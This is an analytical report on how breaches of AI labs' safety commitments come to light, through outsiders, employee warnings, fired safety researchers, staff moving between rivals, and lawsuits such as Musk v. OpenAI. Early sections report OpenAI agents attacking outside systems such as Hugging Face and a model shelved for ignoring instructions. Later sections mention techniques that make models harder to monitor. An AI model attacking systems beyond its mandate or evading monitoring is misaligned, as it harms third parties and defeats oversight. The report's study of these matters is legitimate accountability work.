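Koch and two other critics of OpenAI complain in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that the company kept at least one incident quiet until outsiders found it and refused to tell members of Congress about others. Altman conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI was still reviewing months of agent activity and notifying the organizations affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so the delays need not mean that it was hiding anything. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed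 that their models had attacked outside systems.

No employee seems to have exposed any of the incidents in the table. Outsiders did well at exposing them because a break-in, unlike a skipped safety test, has a victim with records. Hugging Face, for example, had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

### The warnings that executives set aside

Staff exposed what had happened inside OpenAI before the attack. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives to warn that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures, according to Business Standard's copy of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about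 security* (2026).

The newspaper saw the messages, which are good evidence for the warning and the reply. The claim that nothing changed afterward rests on the employees' word. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports an OpenAI spokesman's statement that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them. Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer made most day-to-day security decisions.

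The two employees had found the right weakness. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident, and it plans to monitor its research systems more. The company therefore ended up doing roughly what its employees seem to have wanted, after the harm had occurred. Their warning is still easy to overrate in hindsight, because executives at a large company hear many worries, and a complaint about monitoring is not a prediction that agents will attack Hugging Face.

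OpenAI had at least four internal warnings before 11 July, including the emails. Only the outage is known to have prompted a repair, but the agents were still running a week later.

OpenAI made larger changes after the incidents became public. It announced a brief training pause in August and another on 25 September, just as news of the government websites broke. Publicity may not have caused all of these changes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Internal testing did change that release decision, although OpenAI was under much closer public scrutiny than in the spring.

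The emails became public more than two and a half months after the attack, but they showed that executives had put the release date first, which neither Hugging Face nor the METR team could have found in a log of the agents' actions. A rival wondering whether OpenAI would keep a promise to slow down would probably learn more from the emails than from a full technical account of the attack.

### The dismissals

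On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which calls for independent external evaluators.

Korbak studied whether people can follow a model's reasoning, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, who also worked on that investigation, tested models for signs that they were pursuing unintended goals. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter adopted. All three describe their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October and addressed to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI.

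Balesni was also working with people at other companies on new shared commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI models by reading their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of cheating. Some new designs could make the reasoning harder to read. Because a model's design is usually secret, checking whether companies kept such a commitment would depend largely on employees.

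This work required him to talk to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he coordinated it with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
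| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

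OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The same memo "strongly" endorsed the letter's three recommendations: to keep Altman's September promise of employee-like access for evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and to support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside ones. As part of the third, the researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organizations.

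### Agreed, disputed and unknown

Nobody seems to dispute that Korbak was METR's contact, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Both sides also say they want outside evaluators to keep working at OpenAI, although the researchers fear the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to restrict those evaluators.

The main dispute is whether the three broke a rule they could have known about. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as the work went on. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about confidential documents but no clear rule about what its contact may tell an invited investigator.

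OpenAI has also been unclear about METR's part in the matter. On 1 October it said the violations included work involving an external evaluator. A week later, its comments to Fortune did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled or who received it. Someone told the news site The Information about a technique that makes OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor, and the site published its article on 1 September. The three deny being the source and say the article undermined Balesni's negotiations. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

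The timing is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks, because OpenAI says it dismissed the three after a thorough investigation, which would presumably have begun before anyone signed the accord. The company had also tolerated blunt public criticism. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI had wanted to punish them for their opinions, it could have done so then. This tolerance supports its claim that the dismissals were not about speaking out, but not its claim that the contacts with outsiders broke the rules. As with Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, the public evidence cannot settle the matter.

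No lawsuit by the three seems to have become public. The day before the dismissals became known, the *Washington Post* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation's scope is unclear, so it may never cover the dismissals.

### The effect on colleagues

Employees who stayed at OpenAI have to decide what the dismissals mean for them without seeing the investigation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the company punishes staff for being candid with outside evaluators. Suppose dismissals like these have a 30% chance of happening in a given year at a company that punishes candor, and a 5% chance at one that does not. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's suspicion should rise from 20% to 60%. It should rise even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals,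 because the engineer would see the same thing in either case.

Even a moderate drop in staff's willingness to report would matter. In the disclosure model's example with twenty witnesses, a drop of about a third is enough that the risk of exposure no longer deters a breach.

Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became less willing to speak up. The three researchers say that their former colleagues are afraid to speak, but they are parties to the dispute and no longer work there. The publicity could also have made further dismissals more damaging to OpenAI. The next employee in trouble can quote the company's statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

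The dismissals may do more harm to authorized contact with evaluators than to whistleblowing. Korbak does not claim to have reported any wrongdoing. His job was to talk to METR, and by his account OpenAI never told him which conversation had gone too far. Whoever takes over that job has good reason to share less, which could do real damage because evaluators depend on what the company gives them. The METR team received much more complete data only near the end of its visit, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims then "shifted greatly".

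OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing confidential material. It could give each evaluator and their contact a written list of what the contact may share. For the three dismissals, it could ask someone both sides trust, such as a retired judge, to read the investigation and publish a short finding. If the finding supported the company, other employees would have more reason to believe they could answer an evaluator's questions without losing their jobs.

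## Staff who move between rival developers

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic knows what OpenAI was doing until their last day there. Unlike an invited evaluator, they have worked on the systems, know who makes the decisions and can talk to people at Anthropic every day without OpenAI's permission. But they still owe OpenAI confidentiality, and their knowledge goes out of date.

### Who moves where

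The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Anthropic's ratio partly reflects its growth. A company that grows from 100 to 200 people in a year while losing ten has to hire 110, or eleven for each one who leaves.

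An earlier report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up. Still, both data sets suggest that Anthropic has had far more chances to learn about its rivals from their former employees than they have had to learn about Anthropic.

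Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In June 2026, Google lost two researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues soon followed him. Data on xAI are scarcer, but eight of its engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

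These moves often come in bursts. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), a rough tally of press reports, lists 41 moves between developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Twenty-four were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. A developer may therefore learn a lot about a rival one summer and little for the next year.

More recently, some of Anthropic's staff have gone to OpenAI. Cat Wu, who ran the product side of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI in early November 2026, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the same tool, announced the same move three weeks later. It isn't obvious that either of them could have learned from their job at Anthropic whether the company was keeping a promise about training runs. Leike was an unusually well-placed witness, having co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team.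 But before he joined Anthropic, Fortune had already reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised, so even he may have had little to add.

### How soon staff can move

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that most US states enforce such clauses if they are reasonable. California, where much of the AI industry works, voids them with few exceptions, "no matter how narrowly tailored". Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can block a move by arguing that the employee will inevitably use its secrets in the new job.

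Since 2024, California has also declared these clauses unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, and an employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*. A researcher who signed one elsewhere might therefore escape it by taking a job in California. The statute's reach is uncertain, though, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted a year after it took effect that no California appeal court had yet interpreted it.

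British courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. The TechSpot article *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that people working on projects such as Gemini at DeepMind's British offices often face six-month restrictions, and that senior researchers may face a full year. Some spend this time on garden leave, fully paid but not allowed to work elsewhere. A former employee complained that a year is "forever in AI". Google said it uses non-competes selectively because the work is sensitive.

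Such a delay makes most of the information useless for checking commitments. Suppose a senior researcher in London learns of a forbidden training run in its first month, resigns at once and has to wait a year before joining a rival. They arrive 13 months after the run began, about four months after a fast developer could have released the model. A researcher in San Francisco could start at the rival within weeks.

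### What a mover may say

People who change jobs may take their general skills with them, and they are usually free to describe their own experience, such as feeling that launches were rushed or losing confidence in the leadership. Until OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, its former employees could have lost their shares for saying even this much. Confidentiality contracts typically forbid departing employees to reveal internal facts. Trade secret law adds penalties for passing on information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect.

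The table estimates how these rules would apply to five things that staff might pass on when they move, and how much each would help a rival check compliance.

| What the mover passes on | Legal risk to the mover | Value for checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| An impression that launches were rushed | Low | Low |
| Their own reasons for leaving | Low | Low |
| The fact that a required test never took place | Considerable | High, if the rival believes it |
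| A copy of the release checklist | High | Very high |
| Source code or a training method | Very high | Almost none |

The fact that a developer skipped a test may not count as a trade secret, because much of the value of hiding it lies in avoiding embarrassment. An employee's confidentiality contract could still cover it. Federal trade secret law exempts people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a lawyer, but the exemption doesn't cover telling a competitor.

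The best-known court fight over staff who move between rival developers is between xAI and OpenAI. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had quit three days after selling about $7 million of xAI stock. The company said Li had admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A judge barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li also faced a possible criminal case.

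xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had induced xAI's staff to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and an amended version on 15 June. Her reasons, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, are useful for any developer that wants to listen to new recruits. OpenAI had asked Li to give a presentation about a past project, and the judge called such questions a routine part of hiring. The first slide of his deck carried the word "confidential", but this didn't show that OpenAI's interviewers knew they were hearing trade secrets. Even if they had known, she held, passively receiving a secret is not misappropriation under the federal statute, which requires the company to acquire, disclose or use it.

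xAI has appealed. Its opening brief of 24 August argues that the judge misapplied the statute and wrongly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet. OpenAI, for its part, has asked xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs.

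In a similar dispute, Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July, and OpenAI has since alleged that one of its own former employees took confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). These disputes concern code, files and technical methods. None seems to involve an employee who changed companies and only said whether their former employer had kept a safety promise, so how a court would treat that person is largely a guess.

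The xAI ruling protects a company that hires from a rival much better than it protects the recruit who shares information. OpenAI won twice, while Li lost a job offer and needed a criminal lawyer. The hiring company can't easily extend its protection to a new recruit, and a cautious recruit will say less than the law allows.

A rival may also take a greater risk by acting on a fact about compliance than by using a stolen training method. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains how hard it is to prove that a stolen file shaped anything inside an AI model. But if a rival publicly accuses a competitor of skipping a named test, the competitor can tell that someone talked and may well guess who.

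### How far to trust a former colleague

A developer can learn about a rival by interviewing its staff, even if it doesn't hire them. Li never started work at OpenAI, but xAI says that he had already described his work to OpenAI's head of research and that OpenAI had scheduled meetings with leaders of two technical teams. A developer that interviews ten people from a rival and hires one still hears ten accounts, although candidates have reason to say whatever will get them the job.

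Staff who move to a rival usually talk about their old employer only informally. A remark at lunch that the old company's testing was sloppy may never reach anyone who decides whether to keep a shared commitment, and if it does, nobody will have written it down or checked it. An evaluator would ask which model and which test the remark was about and who signed off on the release, but the new employer's lawyers would probably advise against asking those questions.

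The information also goes out of date quickly. Shazeer and Jumper left Google three months before it signed the White House Accord, so neither can know firsthand whether Google is keeping it. Shihipar is one of the few movers who were still at their old company after the September promises. He left Anthropic on 24 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, and announced his new job on 26 November (Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026)). By then anything he knew about Anthropic's compliance was a month old, and he would have had no inside knowledge of a promise broken in November.

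Unhappy people are more likely to leave, so movers tend to give a worse picture of a company than the colleagues who stayed. Meyer notes that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, and Anthropic heard from some of them but not from those content to remain. The bias is probably weaker among people who move for money, who have less of a grudge but may also care less whether their old employer kept its commitments. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included cash-heavy offers and shares in competitors about to go public, as well as low morale.

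Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of staff who join a rival from an honest company call their old employer careless about safety, compared with 70% of those who come from a company that has secretly broken a commitment. One such complaint should raise the rival's estimate of the chance of a breach from 10% to only about 13%. Five independent complaints would raise it to 37%, but complaints are seldom independent. Researchers who leave often bring friends with them, and a group that has discussed its grievances for months will tell much the same story. A rival that counts these as five separate witnesses could wrongly conclude that the other company has broken a commitment, and break its own in response.

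Specific facts are much better evidence, such as the nine days that OpenAI staff reportedly had to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch.

### Deterrence or tighter secrecy

Leaders who are considering a breach know that some of the witnesses will eventually work for a competitor. Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire put OpenAI's retention rate for people hired in the previous two years at 67%. If a third of staff leave within two years, the chance that every witness stays for six months is about 14% with twenty witnesses and 61% with five.

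Only some leavers join a rival, and fewer will reveal the breach. Suppose that 60% join a rival, which is the combined share of DeepMind's leavers who went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Suppose also, as a guess, that one in five of those convincingly reveals the breach. Each witness's monthly chance of exposing the breach in the disclosure model then rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. With twenty witnesses, the chance of exposure within six months rises from 45% to 57%. With five, it rises from 14% to 19%, well short of the one third needed to deter the company in the example. At an office where every witness has a six-month non-compete, movers would add almost nothing to the chance of exposure within six months.

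These figures don't account for what a witness can no longer see after leaving. They also count telling a rival as equivalent to public exposure. That may be roughly right for a shared commitment, because a company that defects loses much of its advantage once one competitor finds out and stops holding back.

Companies have responded to staff moving between rivals partly with secrecy. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers, to keep competitors from benefiting from them. OpenAI restricts information by project. A company planning a breach could go further and give the few employees who know about it large share grants that vest only after the model is released.

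Lawsuits can also keep staff from leaving or talking. OpenAI argues that xAI sued it to discourage employees from joining a rival, not to protect real secrets, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). OpenAI is a party to the case, and xAI had obtained a restraining order against Li, so xAI's concern about him had some basis. Whatever xAI's motive, other engineers could see the legal trouble Li faced after leaving.

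But secrecy may also drive researchers to competitors. DeepMind's record on keeping and attracting staff worsened at around the same time as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less appealing to research-minded people. Most likely, the prospect of departures deters companies from long breaches that many employees know about, such as a year of forbidden training runs, and pushes them to confine shorter breaches to a handful of well-paid people.

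### What rivals may tell each other

Developers could avoid relying on gossip by exchanging compliance information directly, but antitrust law makes that risky. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat exchanges of sensitive plans as evidence of such an agreement. A record of each company's training runs would reveal its capacity and roughly when its next model will be ready, and competitors are not supposed to coordinate on that kind of information. The subscribers who sued over the September statements already argue that a joint slowdown is illegal.

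A conversation with a new recruit carries less antitrust risk because the old employer has agreed to nothing. Hiring from a rival also doesn't harm competition in itself. LexisNexis reports that in a tentative ruling in the xAI case, Judge Lin said that apart from the alleged pursuit of trade secrets, xAI had given no reason why OpenAI's hiring was anticompetitive. An agreement not to hire each other's staff would carry far more antitrust risk. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over promises not to cold-call each other's employees, and the companies settled. AI developers therefore can't safely agree to close this channel.

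Each company could instead give its training records to the same independent evaluator, which would tell the other companies only whether that company had kept the commitment. Competitors would not learn release dates, and the evaluator could ask someone who had recently left to confirm a record without passing the answer to their new employer. Any contract clause that lets staff talk to the evaluator would have to cover former staff too.

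## Insider accusations in the hands of competitors

A developer that learns of a rival's breach from a new recruit is better equipped than most outsiders to make it public. Its engineers can understand the evidence, it can pay lawyers for years, and it may win the customers and researchers that the accused company loses.

A developer would gain about as much from a false accusation against a rival as from a true one, if people believed it. If the developer wants to escape a shared commitment, it has a further reason to make a false accusation, because the rival's supposed breach is a good excuse for its own. Even a true accusation is easier to dismiss when it comes from a competitor, since the accused company can talk about the competitor's motives instead of the facts.

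### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, claiming that it had broken a promise to remain an open-source nonprofit. The case is the fullest public example of a competitor using insider evidence, although the alleged promise was not a commitment shared among developers.

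Each side questioned the other's motives. Altman called the suit an attempt to use the legal system to slow down a competitor (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026)). In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI called this a sham bid and part of a long harassment campaign, and a judge let it pursue those claims (Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025)). Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI. She mostly refused because his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue" (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026)).

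Former employees first tried to take part in April 2025, when twelve of them asked to file a brief supporting Musk's side of the argument. One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked for another rival, Anthropic, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees (Fortune, 2025). Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025) because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. Facts normally reach a court through witnesses whom the other side can question.

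For the same reason, she later excluded a former executive's posts of 17 May 2024 about leaving OpenAI. The order does not name the executive, but Jan Leike posted his criticism of the company that day. She also stopped OpenAI from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had independently investigated the board's 2023 dismissal of Altman. Resignation posts and company-commissioned inquiries may influence public opinion, but these rules limited their use at trial.

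The most damaging documents came from Greg Brockman's private files, which OpenAI had to hand over during the case. In autumn 2017, he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose). FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the notes. The judge wrote that they could suggest an intention to deceive, and sent the case to trial. But she did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, sixteen months after he wrote the notes.

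The same order quotes an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who heard about OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he asked colleagues. Scott had noticed a possible conflict with donors' expectations, but his remark stayed inside Microsoft until the lawsuit made it public. A competitor that sues can obtain documents that an employee might be fired for copying.

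At the trial in spring 2026, the testimony that came closest to showing a broken safety promise was from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She thought the model posed no great risk but wanted the company to follow its safety procedures reliably. Under cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this speculative (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Because that answer hurt the side that had called her, the rest of her testimony is a little easier to believe.

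Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. She said in recorded testimony that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she also acknowledged that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, which would be surprising if she were simply trying to damage him.

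OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from advanced AI as anyone at OpenAI, and implied that Musk worried most about safety when other people were in charge of it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). The judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026)).

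On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), they concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue. The case put a great deal of insider evidence on the public record, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

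Courts look like a poor place for a rival to enforce a safety commitment. This case took 21 months to reach a verdict, and Brockman's notes were more than eight years old when the judge quoted them. The time limit for suing gives a suspicious rival a reason to sue early, before it has much evidence. Musk could sue over the nonprofit promise because he had been a donor, but a company that had only signed the same accord would not be one. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2025 that several years of emails between Musk and the defendants did not amount to an express contract, although she let him argue that their conduct implied one. Parallel announcements by chief executives would probably be no stronger evidence of a contract.

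### Barret Zoph's move to OpenAI

Companies can also accuse people who leave them. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its cofounder and chief technology officer. About an hour later, OpenAI announced that it had hired him and two colleagues, The Information reports.

The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's dismissal. Murati reportedly told staff it was for "unethical conduct". Gizmodo reported that sources close to Thinking Machines accused him of sharing confidential information with competitors. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him that Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Kahn and Goldman (2026) quote the memo in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira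 Murati’s $12 billion startup* and report that neither Zoph nor either company would comment on the record.

The timing fits both accounts. An employer might accuse a departing executive to discredit him or discourage others from following, or it might finally be acting on an older problem. A source quoted in *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* said Murati dismissed Zoph over such a problem before she knew where he was going. OpenAI had just hired Zoph, so it had an interest in playing down the allegations. No court or regulator seems to have made a finding, so the allegations remain unproven.

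Zoph does not appear to have accused Thinking Machines of breaking any commitment. But an employee who took evidence of a breach to a rival could face similar allegations from their old employer, and outsiders would then have to weigh two accusations from interested parties.

### How much an accusation is worth

In the earlier example, a report raised a rival's estimate of the chance of a breach from 10% to 50%, assuming that only 5% of honest companies faced a false report. If competitors start to encourage or invent accusations, that 5% might rise to 20%. Of 1,000 situations, 100 would still involve a breach, and 45 of those would lead to a report. The 900 honest companies would face 180 false reports instead of 45. Only 45 of the 225 reports would be true, so a report would raise the rival's estimate to only 20%.

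Competitors may also bring more real breaches to light, for instance by paying a witness's legal costs. But even if someone reported every breach, most reports would still be false (36% would be true). The table compares these cases with two others about remedies. All the inputs are invented.

| Situation | Breaches reported | Honest companies accused | Chance that a report is true | Chance of a breach despite silence |
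|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| Rivals add false accusations | 45% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Same, but every breach comes out | 100% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| Harsh penalties frighten all accusers | 25% | 10% | 22% | 8% |
| Only reports with documents count | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

In the second case, a developer that abandoned its own commitment whenever someone accused a rival would be mistaken four times out of five. Its withdrawal would also release others from any obligation they felt, so one false accusation could end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

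### Making accusations more reliable

Of the options in the table, requiring documents improves the odds most, because a test record is harder to invent than a story. But it also means ignoring many true reports, especially reports that a test was never run. Documents can also mislead, because a competitor chooses which pages to publish, and a few lines from someone's private notes may not reflect what the company decided.

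An independent evaluator could reduce that problem by asking for the rest of the file and questioning the witness. A rival would also have less opportunity to exaggerate if other developers heard only the evaluator's conclusion. But the evaluator would need access to the accused company, which could cite the accuser's motives as a reason to refuse. Signatories would therefore have to agree in advance that a documented complaint is enough to start an inquiry, whoever sends it.

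Penalties for false accusations are harder to get right. If they also threaten people who are honestly mistaken, witnesses will keep quiet. In the table's fourth row, harsh penalties halve the rate of false accusations, but a report is hardly more reliable than before. The chance that someone reports a real breach also falls, to 25%, which is below the one-third chance needed to deter the company in the model.

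A better rule would punish only accusations that the accuser knew were false, and would penalize any company that sponsored one rather than its witness. But that knowledge is hard to prove. If an evaluator could prove it in one case out of ten, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the company's expected gain to deter false accusations. The roughly $1 million in legal fees that OpenAI wants from xAI over the failed trade secret suit would be trivial compared with the value of delaying a major competitor.

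Disclosing who pays the accuser is easier, and courts already expect it of paid experts. David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified for Musk about nonprofit governance, told the jury that he charged $1,500 an hour and had earned an estimated $300,000 to $375,000 so far, Piedmont Exedra reports. The jury could take his pay into account, but it also had to consider that he was judging events as Musk's lawyer described them, including an allegation that Altman had released a model without a safety review, and was not confirming that they had happened.

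An employee's relevant interests include shares in a new employer, legal fees paid by a competitor and any promised reward. Publishing these details could identify an anonymous witness, so the witness should disclose them only to the evaluator. An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. A fired engineer with shares in a rival, for example, may have an authentic test record.

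### The comparison with cartels

Competition authorities have long relied on companies to report their rivals. Under the US leniency program, the first member of a cartel to confess and cooperate can escape criminal prosecution. In the European Union, the first to come forward can avoid the whole fine, and later ones can have theirs reduced. Each member must therefore worry that another will report first. In 2000, Christie's gave the US Justice Department evidence that it had fixed prices with Sotheby's, and received amnesty. Sotheby's pleaded guilty and paid a $45 million fine, and its former chairman went to prison.

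Cartel leniency is an imperfect model for rewarding developers that report a rival's breach. A company that applies for leniency is more believable because it admits to a crime, while a developer that accuses a rival admits nothing. Cartel members also know about the offense firsthand because they took part in it, whereas a developer usually has to rely on a rival's current or former staff. The reward in a cartel case is relief from a heavy penalty, and the commitments of 2026 have no penalties to waive. Finally, leniency is meant to make competitors distrust each other so that their agreement collapses, which would be a failure for a safety commitment.

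Leniency would work better for those who took part in the breach. Like cartel members, they have direct evidence and something to lose by admitting their part. Ercole's amnesty for colleagues who corroborate a report could extend to the first participant who comes forward.

The signatories could also offer leniency to a company that reports itself. They might agree to keep their own promises if a developer discloses its breach within 30 days and stops the forbidden work, but allow themselves to withdraw if someone else exposes the breach first. The company's leaders would then have to disclose the breach before an employee did, and the more employees who could recognize it and were willing to report it, the sooner the leaders would have to act.

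## Whether the law protects someone who reports a broken safety commitment

Leniency between companies would do little for an employee who loses their job for reporting a breach. That employee has to rely on whistleblower laws, which differ in whom they cover, what those people may report, and to whom. A hypothetical case illustrates why these differences matter. A cluster engineer in San Francisco works for a large developer that publicly promised to pause a training run. She sees in the job queue that the company has secretly resumed the run. She reports this, and the company fires her.

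Her legal position depends on where the company promised the pause and what it has said since. The company may have written the pause into its published safety framework, or the chief executive may have announced it in an essay. After the essay, the company may have said nothing more about the pause, or a spokesman may have falsely told reporters last week that it was still in force.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

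California's main law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, dates from September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If it fails to follow that framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, points out that this makes the commitments in a framework legally binding.

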